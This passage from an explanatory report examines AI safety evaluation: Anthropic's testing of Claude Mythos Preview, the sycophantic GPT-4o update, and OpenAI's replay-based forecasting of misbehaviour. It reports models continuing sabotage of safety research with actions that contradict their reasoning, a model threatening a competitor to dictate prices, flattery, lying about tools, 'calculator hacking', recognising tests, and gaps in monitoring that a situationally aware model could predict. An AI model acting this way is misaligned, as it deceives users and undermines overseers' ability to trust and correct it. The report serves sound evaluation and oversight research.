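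Mythos Preview did very well on that middle term. In a simulated workplace where the model was under time pressure and had no one to consult, the final version took destructive actions 0.3 percent of the time, less often than any earlier model in the comparison. Anthropic also took real sessions in which a model had behaved destructively, restarted them just before the damage, and compared what the models did next. Mythos Preview was again less destructive than Opus 4.6, though the size of the gap depended heavily on which sessions the researchers used. A test built from known failures also provides little evidence about new kinds of failure.

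Outside testers gave Claude models transcripts in which an AI had already begun to sabotage safety research, and checked whether they would continue. An early version of Mythos Preview did so in 12 percent of cases and a later one in 7 percent, compared with 3 percent for Opus 4.6. When the early version continued, what it said or did failed to match its written reasoning in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for Opus 4.6. The early version never started such sabotage itself, so it might rarely face this situation in practice. In a business simulation run by the testing company Andon Labs, another early version made a competitor dependent on it for supplies and then threatened to cut them off to dictate prices.

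All these scores assume that the model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. By examining its internal activity, Anthropic found evidence that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioural audit. If the same share applied to whole sessions, discarding those sessions would leave more than 1,600 of the 2,300, but the remaining sessions would probably not be representative. When the model openly remarked that it might be in a test, the scenario was usually extreme or contained hints of a test, and testers most need to know how the model would really behave in extreme scenarios.

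Anthropic considered 29 percent low enough, together with its other evidence, to give a reasonably complete picture of the model's behaviour. The figure doesn't show a trend, because Anthropic had not applied the method to earlier models, and it doesn't show that the model behaved differently when it suspected a test. The outside testers were more cautious and warned against reading too much into the absence of spontaneous sabotage. When they asked the early version to tell real sessions from imitations, it was right 78 percent of the time.

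Test awareness probably does not explain what the February review missed, though. The reviewers had repeated their audit with that awareness suppressed, and most of the reasons Anthropic later gave concerned the length and number of sessions.

### Hacking ability and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had much less trouble recognising the model's hacking ability. In one test, researchers gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks, with five attempts for each group. In earlier work, Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it reliably and could exploit four different flaws, where Opus 4.6 could exploit one. The test left out some of the browser's defences, including its sandbox, but the model had also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems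 and browsers. A short test can reveal an ability like this, but researchers have to watch a model for much longer to learn how often it misbehaves.

Anthropic decided against a general release, largely because of these results. It gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, for defensive security work under a programme named Project Glasswing. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Automated monitors looked for misuse but did not block requests, because the partners needed the model's hacking skills to find flaws in their own systems.

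Anthropic said in a footnote that its scaling policy, which sets out its safety commitments, had not required it to limit the release. The model would have passed the policy's formal gate, but the company held it back on its own judgement. Anthropic later released a successor in two forms: Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners, starting with those in Glasswing.

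This staged release was better suited to preventing people from misusing the model than to preventing harm from the model's own actions. Partners such as Apple are unlikely to use it for attacks, but they run systems on which much of the internet depends, so a reckless action by the model there could do far more damage than on an ordinary customer's laptop. Anthropic urged the partners not to use it anywhere its mistakes would be hard to reverse.

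### The dispute over timing

Anthropic published its assessment of the model's risks on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. A post on an AI safety forum, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argued that this was probably too late under the company's own policy.

The policy required such a discussion when Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, but it did not define public deployment. Many Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April, and the post argued that this already counted. One reader replied that "public" naturally meant that ordinary people could use the model, which they still could not. Others pointed out that Anthropic had cited this requirement in the system card, as if the limited release had triggered it.

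A second rule set a 30-day deadline for internal models that posed significant risks beyond those of the public ones. Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models", and it is debatable whether that counts as significant. The 30 days began only when the company determined that a model posed such risks, and the policy set no deadline for deciding. The post called this second case unclear and the first one stronger.

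The second rule matters more for judging internal use as a gate. Even if Anthropic had decided on the first day that the rule applied, it could have waited until late March to publish. By then staff had been using the model for a month. Publishing earlier would have informed outsiders but would not have stopped any of the incidents up to that point. A requirement to finish the assessment before internal use would have delayed that use, but the assessment would have had to rely on the same tests that missed the problem in February.

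### What changed in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on reviews before internal use, so the improvised February check had become a regular step. The most important model to go through it was what the company calls Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic does not plan to release it. A model that stays inside the company never goes through the tests before release, so the review before internal use is its last gate.

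According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic first allowed Model 2 only in parts of the company with better controls. Regulators gave drug companies similar advice after the TGN1412 trial, telling them to leave a gap between dosing the first volunteers. But the reviews at this stage are short, consist mostly of discussions among the people responsible, and rely mostly or entirely on evidence from older versions of the model. thezvi welcomed the gate but argued that the main review should perhaps come before wide internal use, which may pose the greatest danger. OpenAI explained in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it now also treats internal use as a separate stage, with its own alignment tests and close monitoring.

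Because the reviews are so short, much depends on the monitoring that follows, which has gaps. One automated monitor checks completions that include written reasoning and that most staff receive through the most common tools. A second checks a quarter of those in which the model might take an action with real consequences, along with their prompts. A further filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the genuine alarms. Researchers then read about 50 sessions a week. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the unmonitored use.

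The company also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed this to greater uncertainty after the summer's hacking tests and did not say the new models were worse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as saying its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". thezvi found those arguments weaker than expected and leaned towards "medium". Neither rating has a strict numerical definition, so the change probably reflects less confidence in the company's own evidence.

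METR, which later agreed to investigate Anthropic's hacking incidents, reviewed two sections of the company's risk report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. A second team had extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). That team agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The reviews came out on 20 October and 5 November, more than three months after 15 July, the last date the risk report covers.

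## The GPT-4o update that passed its checks and was withdrawn in days

Anthropic's February review missed behaviour that was rare and mostly appeared in long sessions. OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT had a fault so common that users complained almost at once. The update had passed every check, although some of OpenAI's testers had noticed something wrong.

The updated model was sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval, often through flattery or agreement. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives the example of a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled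 their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### From rollout to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT users got by default. Engineers built many candidate versions, kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tested those with some users. Staff called the winning version HH.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Staff monitored user feedback and internal signals over the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began returning everyone to the previous version, which took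 about 24 hours. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The rollback removed only part of the problem. It restored the previous version, GG, which dated from late March, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had received an early sign of trouble in March, in emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

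### What each check measured

OpenAI's offline evaluations score a model's answers to fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. HH did well on these evaluations, but none of the tests used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet made their work part of the release process. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

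The safety evaluations could block a release, but they tested mainly for harm a malicious user might do with the model's help. They also covered answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health. A request for an opinion on a bad business plan falls into neither category. OpenAI also had some tests for deception and false statements, but used them more to track progress than to decide on launches.

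Expert testers talked to the model and judged how it came across, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

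The last check was an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of its users and compares their responses with those of people on another version. The test resembled a drug trial with a control group, but it mainly measured approval and use, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and how often people came back. Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

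OpenAI chose to trust these good numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison agreed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), where he thought the biggest miss was giving the automated tests and user trial more weight than the testers' judgment. The decision may have seemed more reasonable at the time if testers often object to updates that turn out to be fine, but OpenAI has not said how often that happens. Still, the problem was visible before release to people whose job was to look for it, and OpenAI caught it only afterwards.

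### Why good changes added up to a bad one

During training, OpenAI scores a model's practice answers with several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users would like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier chats and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

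An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that *P* is an answer's score on the main signal, *A* is its score for user approval, and *w* is the share of the total weight that goes to approval. The model's reward is

*R* = (1 − *w*)*P* + *wA*

Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering answer gets a higher combined score whenever *w*, the weight on approval, is above one-third. If either of two changes alone raises *w* from 0 to 0.2, the candid answer still scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. Together, the changes raise *w* to 0.4, and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Testing each change alone would miss this, just as trials of single drugs can miss a dangerous combination.

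OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so its explanation is plausible but unproven. In Hill and Valentino-DeVries's simpler version, staff found they had put too much weight on the conversations users liked.

The user trial was poorly suited to finding the model's flattery. Training had pushed the model towards answers that people approve of, and the trial also measured approval, so enrolling more users would not have helped. OpenAI would have needed to measure a separate outcome, such as whether independent reviewers thought the model's advice was sound.

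People liked HH in the trial but complained about it a few days later. One possible reason is that trial results are averages, so mild pleasure among most users can hide strong dislike among a few. Once everyone had the update, those few could also post their worst examples and see that other people had the same problem.

### Did sycophancy become a release test?

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the user trial looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes. Experts quoted by Fortune (2025) thought that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

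OpenAI did test its next major model, GPT-5, for sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better: 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's fast version and 0.040 for its reasoning version. In early user trials of the fast version, sycophantic replies were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying ones. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the tests relied on the same kind of score, they may overstate the improvement, because the model could have learned to avoid the flattery the scorer detects and kept subtler forms.

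Later documents give less information about sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives no score for it, and the July and August 2026 system cards for GPT-5.6 have no section on it. OpenAI may still run the test without publishing the results. When the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, Silberling's *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (2026) described it as still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, which suggests that later models had scores too. But outsiders cannot tell from these cards how the newest models compare, or what score would stop a release.

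OpenAI has instead published more about mental health and emotional reliance, which it added to its standard release tests in October 2025. The first results showed that a model could do well on sycophancy tests and badly on these new ones. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in only 51 percent of difficult conversations about emotional reliance and 27 percent of those about mental health. An October version scored 98 and 93 percent. OpenAI had picked cases that its models handled badly, so the August scores are weak evidence of how the model performed in ordinary use.

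A worse score on these tests does not necessarily stop a release. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features* reports that the fast version of GPT-5.1 scored 94.5 percent on emotional reliance, slightly below its predecessor's 98.6 percent. OpenAI released it anyway. In August 2026 the company again had to weigh a test against a user trial. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in simulated long conversations about self-harm, 9.9 percent of messages from the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which went to Plus and Pro subscribers, broke the rules, compared with 3.3 percent for the previous ChatGPT model. The user trial showed no increase in bad replies. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the difference. This trial was better than the one in 2025 because it counted harmful replies as well as approval, but it may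 still have been too small to settle whether the new model was worse.

### Harm too rare for a user trial

OpenAI acknowledged this weakness in the GPT-5.1 addendum, saying that its results have wide margins of error because harmful replies in sensitive conversations are rare and its user trials are small. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of weekly users who show each sign of difficulty. The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users, the figure Hill and Valentino-DeVries give for that period.

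| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row. Many would have been in distress without ChatGPT, so the figures are not counts of people it harmed.

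Suppose that a new version raised the first share by a fifth, from 0.07 to 0.084 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5 percent significance level, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *n* is about 616,000. A trial with 10,000 people in each group would have, on average, about 7 cases on the old version and 8 on the new, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across 800 million users, however, the same increase would affect another 112,000 people a week.

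The estimates are uncertain because software has to find these users among a huge majority who are fine. Among a million users, a detector that caught 90 percent of the real cases and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag 630 of the 700 real cases and about 1,000 people with no such signs. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since 5 to 15 percent of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

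OpenAI's 2026 system cards do not update these estimates. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts, from replayed conversations, that unacceptable replies about mental health will fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent, but this counts replies, not the people affected.

### Harm that builds over weeks

Flattery is visible in a single reply, so OpenAI could recognise it in a weekend. Dependence on a chatbot may take weeks to develop, as fialuridine's liver damage did, and each reply can look harmless. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to the chatbot about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family.

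A reviewer who read only a few of those replies might have seen only appropriate ones. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that the model's safety training can weaken as a conversation grows. The model may recommend a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then, many messages later, give an answer that breaks the rules. At the time of the April update, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so more days of the same monitoring would not have helped much.

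OpenAI had reason to look for such harm sooner. In 2020, its staff debated whether to supply the companion app Replika, whose users were becoming attached to their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

Controlled studies have not settled how much harm chatbots cause. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week experiment by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. On average, participants felt a little less lonely by the end but socialised slightly less with other people. Researchers assigned them to different kinds of conversation but had no group that went without a chatbot, so these changes could have come from holidays or the season. People who spent longer with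 the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier, to socialise less, and to show more emotional dependence and problematic use. However, participants chose how long to spend, and unhappy people may use a chatbot more.

Participants in such experiments also spend little time with chatbots. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews earlier work in which participants had seven five-minute chats over three weeks, or were encouraged to talk for at least ten minutes a day. Some of the people in Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day. Researchers could not ethically assign volunteers to do that, especially people prone to delusions.

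In OpenAI's newer tests, another AI model plays a troubled user through a long conversation, responding to what the tested model writes. The table shows the July 2026 card's figures for the share of messages that complied with OpenAI's rules. The scores for GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 are for their reasoning versions.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
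| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% |

Newer models are not reliably better. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 on all three subjects, and GPT-5.6 Sol remained worse than GPT-5.4 on self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra improved on Sol in all three.

Warning signs may also be spread over separate chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. The notes improved the rate of safe responses by 39 percent in difficult suicide and self-harm tests, but the company still calls the problem a long-term challenge.

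Simulations can show how a model answers someone who already depends on it, but not whether months of talking to the model made that person dependent, because the simulated user has no life outside the conversation to neglect. To measure that, OpenAI could keep a randomly chosen group of users on an older version for several months and compare their sleep, friendships and distress with those of users on the newer one. Daily return, one of the measures that favoured HH, would not be enough, because it rises both when people find a chatbot useful and when they cannot stop using it. The study would also have to run longer than the usual gap between updates, since OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

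## Forecasting misbehaviour before release by replaying real conversations

Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured how often the model flattered people in ordinary conversations. OpenAI has since found a way to count common faults before release, by having the new model answer old conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes this method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation. OpenAI published a shorter account, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, in June 2026.

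Replaying real conversations is the most direct test yet of whether a check before release can replace monitoring after it. It produces a forecast, such as 20 deceptive replies per 100,000, which researchers can later compare with the rate among real users. Drug companies have no equivalent, because nobody can find out how last year's patients would have fared on this year's drug.

### How the replays work

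The method has five steps.

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with a released model, *Y*. They keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages and delete everything after it.
2. The new model, *X*, writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and settle the instructions for a grader, another AI model that decides whether a reply contains each fault. The share of replies with a fault is the forecast for that fault.
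5. If the company releases *X*, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with *X* and compare the results with the forecast.

The forecast, *r*(*X* → *Y*), is the rate of a fault when model *X* answers conversations taken from model *Y*. For example, *r*(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2) is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers messages that people sent to GPT-5.2. The real rate after model *X* is released is *r*(*X*), and the method works to the extent that *r*(*X* → *Y*) is close to it.

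The new model writes only one reply per conversation, because nobody knows what the user would have said next. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of OpenAI's reasoning models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 faults. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and anything sent through OpenAI's API, so the results cover only part of how people use the models.

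### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The study compared replay with two simpler ways to forecast. The simplest was to assume that each fault would stay as common as it had been in the previous model. The other used difficult prompts, which were real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used these prompts in its system cards and launch decisions.

Replay was good at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in 7. But the methods differed in only 5 of the 13 cases, and 3 of those concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the difficult prompts on extremism, so that method predicted no change, which the study counted as a miss. Across changes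 of every size, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

The forecast rates were less reliable. The median error was a factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. The table shows some of the rates for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
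| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast accurately predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming no change in that rate would have been off by a factor of only about 3.

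To compare the methods overall, the researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real result. If *K* of *N* real replies contain a fault and the forecast rate was *p*, the penalty is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

Replay had a lower (better) penalty than the no-change assumption for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average penalty was slightly higher. Its success on lying about tools roughly offset its miss on invented facts, and calculator hacking pushed its average above that of the no-change assumption. The researchers calculated that if replay were no better than assuming no change, it would still do at least this well about 66 percent of the time (*p* = 0.66), so the study gives no evidence that replay beats the simpler assumption overall.

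Replay did better on the faults whose rates changed most. Its forecast was closer than the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 faults whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. Large changes matter most to a developer, but this comparison favours replay, because nobody knows before release which rates will change most.

To find where the errors came from, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer real GPT-5.4 conversations, which gives *r*(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4). If replay reproduced real use perfectly, this rate would match the real one. It often didn't, and the mismatch explained most of the largest errors. The likely cause was that the study generated its replies with different software from the live service. OpenAI says it has since corrected this. The age of the conversations mattered less. Without the mismatch, the worst forecast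 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging, but it is calculated from one release, and OpenAI has yet to show the improvement on a new one.

Even a perfect replay would be forecasting a rate that changes after release. For a typical fault, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than it changed between releases. OpenAI adjusted the models' standing instructions after release, which probably caused some of that variation.

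### What "outcome-blinded" means

Williams and colleagues call their GPT-5.4 forecasts "outcome-blinded", a weaker claim than saying they made them before release. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released the model. After the release, they made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The two weeks of real use that they planned to measure had ended by then, but nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day, so the results couldn't have influenced the forecasts. The revised forecasts still came too late to affect the decision to release.

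After seeing the results, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes in their comparison figures. Both corrections made replay look worse. The *p*-values in the table show how often replay would do at least this well by chance if it were no better than the rival method.

| Version of the forecasts | Against no change | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
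| 20 April, after release but before seeing results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made before release did not beat either rival by the usual 5 percent significance standard. The corrected forecasts narrowly beat the difficult prompts, but the researchers do not count this as confirmation because they made the corrections after they knew the outcome. Drug trials similarly require statisticians to settle their analysis before anyone reveals which patients took the drug. The team deserves credit for publishing all three versions, since the middle row alone would have looked much better.

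The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. Of the 13 large changes behind the headline result, 9 came from retrospective forecasts and 4 came from the revised GPT-5.4 forecasts.

The automated auditor also has a short record. When the researchers ran it on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, it found calculator hacking, the only new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in these releases. Running the auditor before release would have revealed the problem to OpenAI. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. The team concluded that no new fault was more common than about 3 in 100,000, assuming that the auditor notices anything that happens at least ten times. That assumption has little support, because the auditor's one success was with a fairly common fault.

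### Tests that models recognise as tests

Replay has a clearer advantage in evaluation awareness, which Williams and colleagues measured in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the model a full transcript and asked whether it came from a test or real use. They also searched the original model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and for metagaming, their term for any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

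| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Remarks on being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The model correctly labelled as tests 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from each ordinary test set, including private sets it was unlikely to have seen. It often relied on simple clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution". Most of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

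A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted or act on it, so the remarks and the metagaming are better evidence of a problem. The researchers had another model rate, from 0 to 100, how much metagaming affected GPT-5.2's behaviour. The average was 0.05 for replayed conversations, 50.5 for the scheming tests and 72.7 for the cheating tests. Good behaviour in the scheming and cheating tests may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

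The close match between real and replayed conversations is strong evidence that replay adds few new clues. But the match is an average over mostly mundane requests. The conversations that matter most for safety, such as those in which a model could get away with something serious, may look more like tests, and they are too rare for this to show up in a 5 percent average.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

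Replay is harder when a model works as an agent. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one session, and those files and services will have changed by the time of the replay. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast, as happened in the hacking tests of summer 2026.

Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and some read-only network services.

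To measure realism, the researchers gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time when the simulation was run without the extra material and 49.5 percent of the time with all of it, about the same as guessing. The team had tuned the imitator against this judge over eight rounds, though it also strengthened the judge during that process. A more capable model might still be able to distinguish the two endings.

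As a further check, GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions and misbehaved about as often as it had in the originals. This is an easier test than forecasting a new model's behaviour, because the original session becomes a less reliable guide when the new model acts differently. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 even though replays had forecast that it would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

### Public conversations as a substitute

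Only a developer has millions of recent conversations with its own models. Outside researchers might instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free access to older ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average forecast based on WildChat was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9 percent of the time about which of two models would show more of a given fault.

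WildChat is least reliable for predicting misbehaviour in agentic work, which now causes the most concern. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six faults most connected with agents as for the rest. This is not surprising, since about two-thirds of the conversations they sampled contained at most two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting.

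Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar faults rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader can't tell that a model concealed its uncertainty without seeing that uncertainty in the reasoning.

Public conversations also let researchers compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and used an OpenAI model to judge the replies. For the 11 models that both methods covered, their ranking almost matched the one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios. Either ordinary conversations reveal something about serious misbehaviour, or Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. Sheahan and Carroll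 don't know which, and acknowledge that their judge may have favoured OpenAI's models.

### The arithmetic of rare faults

OpenAI says replay can't be expected to measure faults that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs at exactly that rate would appear once on average in 200,000 replays, and about 37 percent of the time it would not appear at all. The clearest dishonesty Anthropic found during its staff's use of Claude Mythos Preview was even rarer, occurring in fewer than 1 in 500,000 completions.

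Now suppose a fault occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a million replays is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5 percent

The misbehaviour would occur about 100 times in a billion real conversations, or about once a day on a service that handles 10 million conversations a day. The earlier simulation would have had roughly a 90% chance of showing no cases.

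By the rule of three, developers would need about 30 million replays for a 95 percent chance of seeing this fault at least once. The uncertainty in a count of *k* rare events is about √*k*, so measuring the fault's rate to within about 10 percent would require around 100 cases. That would take a billion replays, as many conversations as the real service handles in 100 days.

More computing time can help with this problem, since it lets replay cover more cases without anyone having to write new tests. But the grader also has to improve. If it wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless replies, 10 million replays will produce about 100 false alarms for the one real case, and somebody has to tell them apart. The grader may also have no instructions for recognising a rare fault.

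### Extrapolating to rarer failures

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study mainly by Anthropic staff, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in a test. A model does not always answer the same request in the same way, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. The researchers call the chance that a request produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. A test that sends each request once records only whether the behaviour occurred, not how likely it was.

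These small chances add up. If *n* requests have elicitation probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *pₙ*, the chance that at least one of them produces the behaviour is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*)

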